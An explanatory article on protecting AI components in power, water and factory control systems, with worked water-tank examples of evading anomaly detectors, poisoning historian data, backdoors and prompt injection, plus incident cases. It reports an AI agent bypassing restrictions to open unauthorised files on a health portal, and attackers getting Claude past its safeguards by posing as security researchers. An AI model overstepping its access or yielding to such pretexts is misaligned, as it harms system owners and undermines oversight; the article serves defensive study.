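# Securing AI systems in critical infrastructure against adversarial attack

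## What does AI do in power, water and factory control systems?

Securing AI in critical infrastructure means protecting the learned models that help run power grids, waterworks and factories from people who try to deceive, corrupt or misuse them. It combines two older fields, industrial control system security and adversarial machine learning. The latter studies how deliberately chosen data can make a model err. Because these models help run equipment that moves water, current and chemicals, a wrong output can do physical harm.

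Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from office information technology (IT). The standard American reference, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), places OT in all sixteen sectors that the US government counts as critical infrastructure, including dams and hospitals. An AI component is a learned model inside a larger plant or grid system, together with the software that supplies its input and uses its output.

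### A water tank and its control loop

In a simple example, a pump lifts water into a tank, and a small town draws water from the bottom. A sensor measures the water level, and a flow meter on the pump's outlet pipe measures the water coming in. Both instruments report to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and controls pumps, valves and breakers. An engineer has programmed the PLC to start the pump when the level falls below 2 metres and stop it when the level reaches 4 metres.

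This is a control loop. The sensor takes a measurement, the controller compares it with a target (the set point), and the actuator, here the pump, changes the physical process, which changes the next measurement. Because the result feeds back into the decision, engineers call it a closed loop. A pump on a timer would run in open loop, and one that a worker switches by hand is in manual mode. According to NIST, loops in plants repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes, and one loop often supplies the set point for another.

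The tank's level changes at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the area of its floor. With a floor of 50 square metres and a pump that delivers 100 cubic metres an hour, the level rises 1.2 metres an hour when the town draws 40 cubic metres an hour, and 2 metres an hour, the maximum, when nobody draws water. Anyone who falsifies the level reading therefore has to keep it consistent with the flow meter's readings.

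Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems let operators monitor and control scattered sites, such as a town's water tanks, without visiting each one. A control centre collects readings from the sites and can send back new set points. It may poll each site every few seconds or once a minute. Water networks, pipelines, railways and electricity grids all rely on SCADA. A refinery or power station, with everything on one site, more often has a distributed control system (DCS), in which a supervisory computer coordinates many local controllers. In both cases, operators follow the process and change set points on screens called human-machine interfaces. A database called the historian stores past readings and commands. It is also the obvious source of training data, because it holds years of the plant's behaviour in time order.

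Some processes are dangerous enough to need a second, separate layer of protection. Chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants have safety instrumented systems, which use their own sensors, logic and actuators solely to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Our tank would more likely have a simpler version, a float switch near the rim that cuts the pump's power regardless of the PLC's commands. Designers traditionally kept safety systems apart from the rest of the control network, though NIST notes that some modern products combine the two. With a separate switch, an AI model that wrongly estimates the water level can overfill the tank only if the switch also fails or someone has made it depend on the model.

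### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue model, which arranges a company's computers in levels, from the instruments that touch the process up to the office network. A device's level depends on what it does, regardless of its physical location. The levels also guide where firewalls go. NIST advises against any direct connection between an office computer at Level 4 and anything at Level 2 or below.

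*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) uses the same levels to map AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this December 2025 guidance with two other American agencies and counterparts from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The table below shows the uses it lists alongside the tank.

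| Purdue level | In the tank example | AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, flow meter, pump | Source of data for training predictive models and for spotting large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | The PLC | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA system and operator screen | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
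| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian | Forecasts of when equipment will need maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning and accounts offices | Language models and AI agents for office workflow; joint analysis of OT and IT data to find threats and set priorities |

CISA describes these applications as "established and potential", so the table shows where AI can be used but not how often it is. Predictive models that work on numbers are used at Levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which take in and produce text, are used mostly in the business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

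"AI" covers several different things. Traditional statistical modelling fits formulas to data under stated assumptions, such as that a relationship is roughly linear, and engineers have forecast demand this way for many years. Machine learning drops most of those assumptions and uses an algorithm to find complicated patterns in examples. A language model could answer a technician's question about the pump from its manual. An AI agent, a system built on a model that can take actions through software tools, could then order the spare part. CISA also classes ladder logic, the diagram-like language in which engineers program PLCs, as AI that involves no learning. By that definition the tank's two-line rule is AI, so a company with nothing more advanced could answer yes when a survey asks whether it "uses AI".

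Operators sometimes get AI without choosing it, because vendors now build models, such as ones that predict a power grid's frequency, into the devices they sell. CISA warns that some of these products may need an internet connection to work. A Level 1 controller that connects to its vendor's cloud service is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the levels, which is to keep such equipment several barriers away from the internet.

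### Watching, advising and acting

For security, it is more useful to classify a component by how its output is used than by its level, which describes where it is. CISA separates passive systems, whose recommendations staff can put through the plant's usual change-approval procedure, from active systems, which influence control directly. Passive systems can usefully be divided further into those that monitor and those that advise.

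Some AI components only watch the process, reading data and raising alarms. The usual example is an anomaly detector, a model that learns normal behaviour and flags departures from it. At the tank, it might flag a pump that runs while the level stays flat. Its mistakes affect the process only through people. A missed alarm leaves a fault or an intruder undisturbed, while repeated false alarms distract operators and can lead them to stop a healthy plant.

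Some AI systems go a step further and give advice. A maintenance model might estimate from vibration and power consumption that the pump's bearing has a month left. CISA describes a fictional company that wants 30 days' warning of generator failures and hopes to cut downtime by 25%. The risk CISA names is that the company replaces good equipment too early. The opposite error, leaving a failing generator in service because the model gave no warning, is surely the more serious one and the one a saboteur would prefer.

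The third kind of component is active, meaning that its output changes a set point or switches equipment without a person approving each step. One example is a model that forecasts the town's demand and adjusts the tank's start and stop levels to suit, so that the pump runs when electricity is cheap. Another is load balancing inside a controller. CISA cautions that problems with active systems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

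These categories describe how a model's output is used, so the same model may fall into any of the three. A demand forecast advises when a planner reads it in a spreadsheet, but acts when it feeds the pump schedule. An anomaly detector that only watches begins to act once someone connects its alarm to an automatic shutdown. Operators' habits can also move a system from advising towards acting. An operator who has approved the last five hundred recommendations without change is no longer much of a check on the next one, and CISA fears that heavy reliance on AI could erode manual skills, which would weaken the check further. An assessment therefore has to trace a model's output to its final use, regardless of how the vendor describes the model.

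### Safety first, and slow repairs

Office security traditionally ranks confidentiality first, then integrity (nobody has altered the data), then availability (the system works when needed). In a plant, NIST puts safety first, followed by availability, integrity and confidentiality. In the tank example, a stranger learning that the water is at 3.1 metres does little harm, but the town may run out of water if the PLC goes down for an afternoon, and the tank overflows if the pump fails to stop. Failures also spread between systems. NIST describes how losing a communications link in a power grid could take a large generator offline, black out a region and halt the water treatment works that depend on its electricity.

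The order of the middle terms is not fully settled, since the same guide's summary places integrity alongside availability. There is a strong case for ranking integrity higher in plants with AI components, because a model that runs without interruption on falsified readings is available but worse than having no model. Secrecy still matters too. Network diagrams and safety documentation remain useful for years to someone planning an attack, and CISA points out that process readings, which would otherwise lose their value quickly, can persist in statistical form inside a model trained on them.

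These priorities rule out many practices that are routine in an office. Restarting a computer may halt production. Encryption adds delay, which some control loops cannot tolerate, and a login screen that locks after three wrong passwords is dangerous if it keeps an operator from using the stop button. NIST calls any security measure that impairs safety "unacceptable".

Plants run old software partly because controllers are hard to patch. The vendor and the operator must test each update, and the operator must schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Some systems must also be revalidated afterwards. Many controllers lack the memory for modern security software, and adding a third-party product can void the support contract with the only company able to repair the machine. OT typically lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment. According to NIST, a system can last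 more than 20 years, by which time the maker may have stopped issuing patches.

Learned models are poorly suited to control systems whose operators avoid frequent changes. When the town grows or an engineer replaces the pump, the old data no longer describe the tank, and a model trained on them becomes less accurate, an effect known as drift. The model then needs retraining, possibly several times within the life of one PLC. Each retraining is another chance for bad data to enter the model, but a model that is never retrained flags the tank's new normal operation as a fault.

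### How many operators use AI

The best recent figures come from Cisco, a network-equipment maker with a commercial interest in the subject. Its *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026), produced with Sapio Research, is based on responses from more than 175 decision-makers in 19 countries, all at utilities with annual revenue above $100 million. Asked about AI in industrial operations, 45% reported broad deployment across several sites and 17% reported mature deployment at scale. Cisco combines these two groups to describe 62% as "actively deploying AI at scale". Another 23% had early deployments in selected areas, and 15% were exploring or running pilots.

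Those four answers add up to 100%, and no published category covers firms that do not use AI. The survey shows how far along the respondents thought they were, but we cannot use it to work out what share of utilities use AI.

Cisco compares what the early and mature groups use AI for. Process automation is common in both (61% and 63%), while energy optimisation rises from 51% to 70% and predictive maintenance from 37% to 57%. But 17% of 175 is about 30 companies, and even in a perfectly random sample of that size, a percentage near 50% could be off by about 18 points either way. The answers about the future are also weak evidence. Only 31% plan to use AI to forecast power demand over the next five years, yet 60% name energy forecasting and demand planning among the areas where they expect the greatest business impact. Perhaps many already forecast with AI and so did not count it as a plan,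 or perhaps they answered quickly.

Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026), the edition for all industries, surveyed more than 1,000 people and found nearly the same result, 61% at scale. About 44% of respondents worked in IT departments and about 3% in OT, although Cisco's publicity described them as "operational technology decision‑makers". Roughly 1%, or about ten respondents, came from water and wastewater companies. The figures therefore provide a fair amount of information about large electricity and manufacturing companies, as their IT managers see them, but almost none about municipal waterworks.

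Adoption figures are much smaller when surveys ask narrower questions. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) announced a Takepoint Research survey, sponsored by Nozomi and another security vendor, that covered only AI for OT cybersecurity. In that survey, 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning such tools, but only 7.9% had deployed them for more than one security function.

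S&P Global asked energy and utility companies which kinds of AI they had "fully integrated" across the organisation. Generative AI, which includes language models, came first at 35%, followed by agentic AI (27%), rules-based AI (24%) and pattern recognition (23%). Rules-based automation runs in practically every plant that has a PLC, so the 24% figure suggests that respondents were thinking of their office software.

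The surveys give little information about how many models act on a process without a person in between, which matters most for security. Cisco's "process automation" could mean a model that adjusts a valve or one that files a work order. Cisco argues that scaling AI requires a shift from workflows with a human in the loop to "machine-to-machine decisioning". CISA and its partner agencies urge operators to limit decisions made without a human in the loop.

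## How does attacking an AI component differ from attacking a computer?

An ordinary intruder exploits a mistake in software or its administration, such as a programming error or a password that nobody changed. An attack on an AI component can succeed without any such mistake, because the attacker uses data that the model is designed to accept. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of these attacks, does not cover break-ins to the underlying computers, which older taxonomies address, but it notes that many AI systems are vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

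### What the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can reach and can change. A claim that a detector is secure means little without one, because no detector can withstand an intruder who controls all of its input.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the property they violate. An integrity attack makes the model give the output the attacker wants, such as no alarm while our water tank overfills. An availability attack makes the model useless, perhaps by causing so many false alarms that operators switch it off, or by feeding it inputs that take too long to process for a control loop. A privacy attack extracts information about the model or its training data, such as when a factory draws water. For models that generate text or images, the taxonomy also includes misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions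 on what the model may produce.

A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its training data and internal structure. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and observe the answers. Grey-box attackers fall anywhere between the two. For example, an intruder might know which product a waterworks bought but not the parameters the model learned there. Researchers often assume white-box knowledge to test the worst case.

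*Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) argues that a threat model for an industrial plant must also state how well the attacker understands the physical process. An attacker who cannot predict how the process will respond can only choose the best false reading for the next moment, and cannot take back readings already sent. This helps the defender less than it might seem, because anyone planning more than crude sabotage needs to understand the process anyway. The paper also considers whether the attacker can choose when to strike and whether they must fool a human operator as well, though on a power grid events can move too fast for an operator to intervene.

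Access is the attacker's position, which may be on the OT network, in the office, at the vendor or outside all three. Capability is what the attacker can change from there, which may be the training data, the live input, the model's parameters or its source code, though some attackers can only send queries. Small differences in position can be decisive. An intruder who falsifies the level reading before it reaches the PLC disturbs both the control loop and the detector. The task is easier for an intruder who can falsify only the copy sent to the detector, which leaves the loop alone.

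### The main kinds of attack

Evasion changes a model's input during operation so that it gives a wrong output. A white-box attacker can calculate which changes will move the output most. A black-box attacker can probe the model, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries according to Vassilev and colleagues, or train a substitute model, develop the attack on it and then use that attack on the target. The second method often works because models trained for the same task tend to err on similar inputs. Real attackers may use simpler methods. Researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping and blurring images.

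Data poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns. A plant detector is exposed each time it is retrained to correct for drift, because if someone falsifies a sensor's readings while the historian records the new data, the detector can learn that the false pattern is normal. The taxonomy lists this under availability, with attacks that degrade a whole model, but to an operator, a detector that stays quiet during a real attack looks more like an integrity failure. A backdoor is a subtler form of poisoning that makes the model err only when a chosen trigger appears in its input. Poisoning is hard to carry out because it requires some control over training. The recorded cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe include Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which both learned continuously from material that strangers sent in, whereas a historian does not normally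 accept data from outsiders.

In model extraction, the attacker uses a model's answers to build a working imitation. The imitation usually serves a further attack, such as an evasion that the attacker can test on it in private. The public can't query a detector inside a waterworks, so an intruder there would more likely copy the model file or train a substitute on stolen historian data.

In a supply-chain compromise, a supplier, or someone who has broken into the supplier, delivers a model that already contains a backdoor. The backdoor can survive further training by the buyer, and an auditor can learn far less from a model's weights than from source code. Engineers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on a small device. Researchers have shown that a language model can appear harmless at full precision and behave harmfully once compressed. Models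 in controllers are mostly small numerical predictors, not language models, but the result is still a good reason to test the version that will run.

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in material that a language model reads, and the model follows that text as an instruction. This works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. An attacker could hide such text in a pump manual that the waterworks' assistant consults. The taxonomy calls this form indirect because a third party plants the text and the legitimate user is often the victim.

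### Flaws, inputs, repairs and traces

| | Attack on a computer | Attack on a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Software flaw, weak password or missing authentication | Behaviour that the model learned from data |
| Input | Malformed data, or a command that the sender has no right to give | Readings or text that look valid |
| Repair | Patch the flaw or close the account | Retrain on checked data and test again |
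| Traces | Logins, new files, unexpected connections | Wrong outputs that resemble drift or a faulty sensor |

In OT, the contrast between inputs is less sharp than the table suggests. Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025), in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, stress that Modbus and DNP3, industrial protocols from 1979 and 1993, came without a way to check who had sent a command. An intruder on such a network can switch off a cooling pump with a well-formed message, and a firewall that admits Modbus traffic will let it through. An engineer can still write a rule against a valid command in the wrong circumstances, such as running the pump when the tank is above 4 metres, but nobody can list in advance all the combinations of readings on which a learned model will err.

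AI components differ from conventional software more in how they are repaired than in their inputs. A software patch may be slow to install in a plant, but it normally removes the flaw it addresses, whereas a retrained model may share the old one's weakness for the same reason that evasion attacks carry over from a substitute model to its target. Defenders also have less assurance that a model is secure. Mathematicians can prove some ciphers secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues report no comparable proofs for the widely used learning algorithms, so most defences rely on tests against known attacks.

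An attack on an AI component can look like an ordinary fault. A level sensor that reads 10 centimetres low produces the same numbers whether it is ageing or an intruder has altered it. Building a second model to recognise manipulated inputs is in general as hard as making the first model resist them. CISA adds that operators may struggle to diagnose an AI system's errors because they cannot follow how it reached its output. But the attacker had to get in somewhere, and may well have left ordinary traces there. An unexplained run of bad predictions is therefore a reason to check the access logs as well as the instrument.

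### Why a few false sensors matter more than many tiny changes

Much of what researchers know about evasion comes from images, where the usual attacker makes a change too small for a person to see. To put this formally, let *x* be the list of numbers that a model receives and *δ* the list of changes that the attacker makes to them. Two common ways to limit the attacker are:

- **L-infinity:** max |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε*. Every number may change, but none by more than *ε*.
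- **L0:** the count of non-zero *δᵢ* ≤ *k*. At most *k* numbers may change, by any amount.

Tiny changes can fool an image model because their effects add up across many inputs. In the simplest model, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights *wᵢ*. Under the L-infinity limit, an attacker can change each input by at most *ε*, and so can move the output by as much as *ε* times the sum of all |*wᵢ*|. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If every weight is 0.1 and *ε* is 0.01, the output can move by about 150. With the same weights and *ε*, the output of a model with three inputs, such as tank level, inflow and pump status, could move by only 0.003.

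The L-infinity limit also describes a plant intruder's situation badly. It assumes that the intruder has enough access to write to every instrument, but allows only a tiny change to each. Some signals cannot be changed slightly, such as one that turns a pump on or off. The intruder cannot change others at all, because they are encrypted or because altering them would break the message. Zizzo and colleagues conclude that an attacker in this domain always works under at least some L0 limit, set by the number of channels the attacker can control.

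Counting individual numbers would still be misleading, because a detector usually reads data from a stretch of time. A hundred successive readings from one sensor are a hundred inputs to the model, but an intruder can falsify them all by compromising that one device. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, by Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, therefore counts whole sensors and actuators.

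The tank illustrates the difference. Suppose that its rim is at 5 metres and that an intruder holds the reported level at 3.9 metres, just below the point at which the PLC stops the pump. While the town draws 40 cubic metres an hour, the real level climbs 1.2 metres an hour and reaches the rim after 55 minutes. By then the level reading is wrong by 1.1 metres, but the intruder has not altered the flow meter's reading, so *k* is 1. An L-infinity limit of 1% of the level sensor's 5-metre range would instead restrict the error to 5 centimetres. The PLC would then stop the pump at 4.05 metres at most, instead of 4, so the tank would not overflow and nobody would notice the change.

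The PLC's rule uses only the level, but an anomaly detector can compare the level with the flow. If 100 cubic metres an hour are entering and the level stays flat, the town must be using all 100. That is implausible at three in the morning, and the residual (the gap between the measured value and the model's prediction) grows by 2 centimetres a minute. A constant false reading can therefore raise an alarm, as Zizzo and colleagues note of their own water-treatment example. To avoid this, the intruder must also falsify the flow meter, which brings *k* to 2. If the detector also uses the pump's power consumption, *k* rises to 3. But one false sensor may be enough at an hour when the town really does use nearly 100 cubic metres, so the threat model should include the timing of the attack.

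In experiments on a water-treatment testbed, a small working plant built for research, an intruder with white-box knowledge had to alter about three of the 12 monitored sensors on average to hide an attack. The number of altered sensors, or L0 count, can overstate the difficulty of an attack, because several sensors often report through the same PLC, and an intruder who takes over the PLC may control them all. An intruder who can write to the historian can change every channel that a model reads from it, which makes tiny, widespread changes feasible again. Defenders therefore need to count the separate devices that an intruder would have to control.

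### The objection that the AI is beside the point

An attacker can make a tank overfill by freezing its level reading, without involving machine learning. If the network's protocols do not authenticate commands, an intruder may be able to send commands directly to the equipment instead of tampering with the sensor. Why would an intruder with that access attack the model?

If a plant's only AI component estimates when a bearing will wear out, an intruder who already controls the pumps and wants immediate damage gains nothing by deceiving it. The operator of such a plant should spend first on keeping intruders away from the pumps. Deceiving the model can help an attacker when the model is one of the safeguards against that damage, or when deceiving it lets someone without access to the pumps cause damage.

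A detector that raises an alarm once the residual reaches 10 centimetres does so five minutes into the attack on the tank, leaving an operator 50 minutes to cut the pump's power by hand. If an intruder deceives the detector, the operator loses those 50 minutes. A working float switch would still prevent the overflow, but many kinds of damage build up slowly without crossing any fixed threshold. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, altered the speed of Iranian uranium centrifuges while replaying normal readings to the operators' screens, as Malikussaid and Sutiyo recount. It deceived people rather than a learned model, but a saboteur who needs time has the same reason to deceive either.

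An attacker who has never touched the OT network can still influence an AI component through the outside data it uses. Suppose that the waterworks' demand model uses a commercial weather feed to set the tank's start and stop levels. An attacker alters the feed to make a hot day look cool, and the model lowers the stop level from 4 metres to 2.5. That evening the town draws 160 cubic metres an hour while the pump delivers 100, so the level falls 1.2 metres an hour. Starting at 2.5 metres, the tank runs dry after 2 hours and 5 minutes, instead of the 3 hours and 20 minutes it would have lasted from 4 metres. The loss of 75 minutes is modest, but it required no plant password and could matter a good deal during a fire or a power cut. Training data can be vulnerable in a similar way. Public datasets sometimes consist of lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of those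 domains and replace their contents.

Poisoning can also take effect long after the break-in. An intruder who alters historian records in March may lose access in April, when staff change the passwords and restore the controllers. If engineers retrain the detector on those records in June, it starts to misbehave only then, when staff believe the system is clean. Incident response that covers only computers and accounts would miss the altered records.

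### Which ordinary controls still apply

Most ordinary security measures also help protect AI components, and CISA names access control, auditing and encryption. Restricting who can write to the historian makes poisoning harder. Authenticating messages between a sensor and a detector stops anyone from altering readings on the way, although, as Malikussaid and Sutiyo point out, a compromised sensor can send false readings with a genuine signature. Cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file, expose later tampering with a model or its training data, but not a backdoor that was already present when someone computed the hash.

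Query limits slow model extraction, though a determined and well-funded attacker can get around them. CISA also encourages operators to push data out of the OT network to the AI system, so the system needs no standing connection back in. An attacker who takes over a cloud-hosted model then has no ready-made route to the controllers. This arrangement suits models that monitor or advise. A model that adjusts set points needs some path back to the plant, so the operator has to restrict what the model can change as well as who can connect.

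## Which kinds of incident are recognised, and which have happened?

"AI incident" can mean several kinds of event that need different fixes. An intruder may deceive a plant's detector or use a language model to write the tools for an ordinary break-in, and a model can also fail without an intruder. Better passwords help against a break-in whether a person or a model wrote the tools, but they don't help when a demand forecast fails because the town has grown.

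### How DHS, the Energy Department and MITRE classify incidents

*Mitigating AI Risk* (DHS, 2024), the US Department of Homeland Security's guidelines for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, divides AI risks into three categories. The department released the guidelines on 29 April 2024, after CISA, which is part of the department, analysed risk assessments from the federal agencies responsible for the sixteen critical sectors.

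Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* defines three kinds of incident. An attack using AI is a physical attack or cyberattack on infrastructure that someone enhances with AI. An attack targeting AI systems is aimed at the AI that supports the infrastructure. Failures in AI design and implementation are deficiencies in how people plan, build or run an AI tool that make it malfunction and disrupt operations. A law firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *Security snippets DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure*, gives examples of the last two kinds. Attacks targeting AI include evasion and model extraction, while failures include inconsistent maintenance, brittleness (a model works in testing but fails under new conditions) and relying on a model too much or too little.

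Hogan Lovells calls the third category "inaccuracies" instead of "failures", but "inaccuracies" is too narrow for its examples. A model that is accurate on average can still cause problems once operators stop checking it.

DHS includes failures because its guidelines cover safety as well as security. It uses NIST's definition of a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. A tank overflow can cause such danger whether it is accidental or deliberate.

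The US Department of Energy's 2024 assessment of AI in energy infrastructure used four categories: unintended failure, adversarial attack on AI, hostile use of AI, and compromise of the AI supply chain. DHS has no single equivalent of the last category. Hogan Lovells lists supply-chain vulnerabilities under failures, but a supplier's employee who plants a backdoor in the tank's detector is attacking an AI system. A separate category for such cases is useful because the investigator has to start with what the vendor delivered and may find nothing wrong on the plant's own network.

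MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computers and industrial control systems. Both break an attack into steps, so a single incident can have a dozen entries. This helps investigators establish what an intruder did and in what order, but it does not suit accidents.

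| DHS | Department of Energy | MITRE |
|---|---|---|
| Attack using AI | Hostile use of AI | Mostly ATT&CK, which has an entry for attackers who obtain AI tools |
| Attack targeting AI systems | Adversarial attack on AI; compromised AI supply chain | ATLAS |
| Failure in AI design and implementation | Unintended failure | No equivalent |

### A procedure for sorting cases

DHS designed its categories for risks an operator should prepare for, and real events can fall into more than one. Four steps are usually enough to classify an incident.

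1. Establish that an AI system played a part in the event.
2. Ask whether a person set out to get in, or to do harm, without permission. If nobody did, record a failure in design or implementation, however hostile the system's behaviour looked.
3. If somebody did, ask what that person did with the AI. Deceiving, corrupting or copying a model is an attack targeting AI, and using a model as a tool is an attack using AI. Record both where both apply, and note whether any tampering took place at a supplier.
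4. Record the harm that occurred separately from the harm that could have followed, together with who reports it and how they know.

Some attacks on infrastructure companies are not relevant here because they do not involve AI. Origin Energy, Australia's largest electricity and gas provider, suffered a data breach in late July 2026 that exposed the card and bank details of around 900,000 current and former customers. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) includes the breach in a list of Australian hacks but does not mention any AI involvement in it, so on that account it was an ordinary data breach.

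The event that prompted the list is harder to classify. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending bypassed restrictions on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme, and gained access to files it was not authorised to open. The known harm is the unauthorised access itself. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the incident in September, he said the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network, and OpenAI reported that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

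For the people who run the portal, this was an intrusion, and Cyprus Mail calls it hacking. But OpenAI says its models were trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend". If so, nobody set out to break in, and the case is a failure in AI design and implementation. That classification depends for now on what OpenAI reports about its own intentions, and it would change to an attack using AI if the Australian investigation found that someone had told the agent to get past the restrictions.

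Even if classed as a failure, the case fits DHS's scheme awkwardly, because DHS seems to have had mainly an operator's own AI tools in mind, which the operator can test, restrict or switch off. The faulty AI belonged to OpenAI, so the portal's operator could not repair it, but it could protect the files as it would against a human intruder.

### The attempt on a water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, unidentified attackers used two commercial AI products, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, to help them break into several Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security, a cybersecurity company, recovered a large collection of the attackers' materials in late February and published detailed findings in April. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, Gambit found that nine government agencies were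 affected and that the losses included 195 million identities and tax records.

Others dispute parts of this account. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* puts the number of government organisations at 11, in addition to a municipal water utility. According to SC Media, Mexico's tax authority and national electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. The attackers' own files are good evidence of what they attempted but weaker evidence of what they obtained, since intruders can misjudge or exaggerate the value of what they copied.

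The water utility serves the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit asked Dragos, an OT security company, to analyse that part of the campaign, and Dragos examined more than 350 recovered items, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attackers compromised the utility's office network in January 2026 and then instructed Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that passes data between the industrial systems and the office and offers monitoring and control through a web page. It assessed the server as a valuable target, researched the vendor's documentation and tried automated password guesses on the login page, all of which failed. Dragos found no further evidence that the attackers had breached the OT environment.

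Dragos emphasises that Claude identified the industrial system "independently", although the attackers had told it to explore the network, so finding an interesting server was part of its task. As far as Dragos could see, they gave it no instructions about industrial equipment and showed no sign of knowing much about it themselves. An intruder in an office network who would once have passed over that server without recognising it may now learn what it does within hours.

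The AI also made the attackers faster. Claude wrote their 17,000-line main program and revised it as parts failed. A separate tool for controlling compromised machines went from basic to finished within two days. Dragos estimates that the AI did in hours what would traditionally take days or weeks. But Dragos found nothing new or specific to industrial control in the techniques, most of which are described in public sources.

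Dragos sells OT monitoring, so it stands to benefit from one of its conclusions, that prevention alone is becoming less effective and operators also need to watch their OT networks. It also reports that it has not seen AI autonomously compromise and disrupt infrastructure in its investigations, and that some public discussion has amplified fear and hype. These statements are more persuasive because Dragos has a commercial interest in alarming customers.

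The attackers used AI against the utility, and in doing so they also attacked an AI system, Anthropic's Claude. SC Media reports that Claude flagged requests to delete logs and command histories, and that the attackers got around its safeguards by presenting themselves as authorised security researchers. This counts as misuse in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. Claude had no role in running Monterrey's water supply, so the case does not show how well a learned model inside a waterworks would withstand manipulation.

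### The August 2026 warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the National Security Agency and its partners published an advisory on attacks against a widely used family of PLCs (NSA, 2026). The advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), warns of "AI-generated exploitation scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools". The most targeted sectors were critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities.

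The agencies state as fact that attackers are scanning for PLCs exposed to the internet and working on ways to compromise them, which they call "an active threat". They assess that this activity is "likely intended as persistent reconnaissance", in preparation for causing operational effects later. They mention equipment damage and the manipulation of emergency shutdown systems only as examples of what unauthorised access "could result in".

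Some secondary accounts blur these differences. George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI published an article whose headline, *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, suggests that attacks are in progress. The article itself mainly describes reconnaissance, development and testing "rather than confirmed destructive attacks", which is closer to what the agencies wrote.

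Even so, the activity goes somewhat beyond looking, since the agencies list both reading and writing of data blocks, the areas of memory where a PLC keeps the values its program uses. They suggest that the attackers may be testing their abilities or positioning themselves for later. At our tank, an attacker who can write to such a block might be able to change the level at which the pump stops. The targeted models also include a line of safety controllers, and an attacker with access to both the ordinary controller and the safety controller is far more dangerous than one with access to the ordinary controller alone.

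The attackers used AI to help write the scripts from public information about the controllers. The agencies believe that this is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required", while Dragos found that in Monterrey AI made the work faster but added no new industrial capability. These judgements are compatible, because an attacker can do familiar things sooner and with less training. The weaknesses are also familiar. A competent person could exploit outdated software, default passwords or direct exposure to the internet with a script written by hand.

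The advisory does not identify the attackers or any victim, say how many sites were affected, or explain how the agencies know that AI produced the scripts. Such omissions are normal in a public warning meant to get equipment off the internet quickly, but they mean that outsiders cannot check the claim about AI or use the advisory to count incidents.

The case also exposes a problem with CISA's definition of AI, which includes ladder logic. The attackers' tools give them access to ladder logic programs. By CISA's definition, someone who rewrites the tank's two-line pump rule has attacked an AI system, and so has almost everyone who has sabotaged a PLC by altering its program. The category of attacks targeting AI is useful only if it is limited to learned models and the software around them. Under that narrower definition, the Siemens activity is an attack that uses AI against conventional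 equipment.

### A failure with no attacker

Transport, one of the sixteen critical sectors, has had a well-documented AI failure that hurt someone. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered the car towards the edge of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise described the fault in a recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that covered 950 vehicles.

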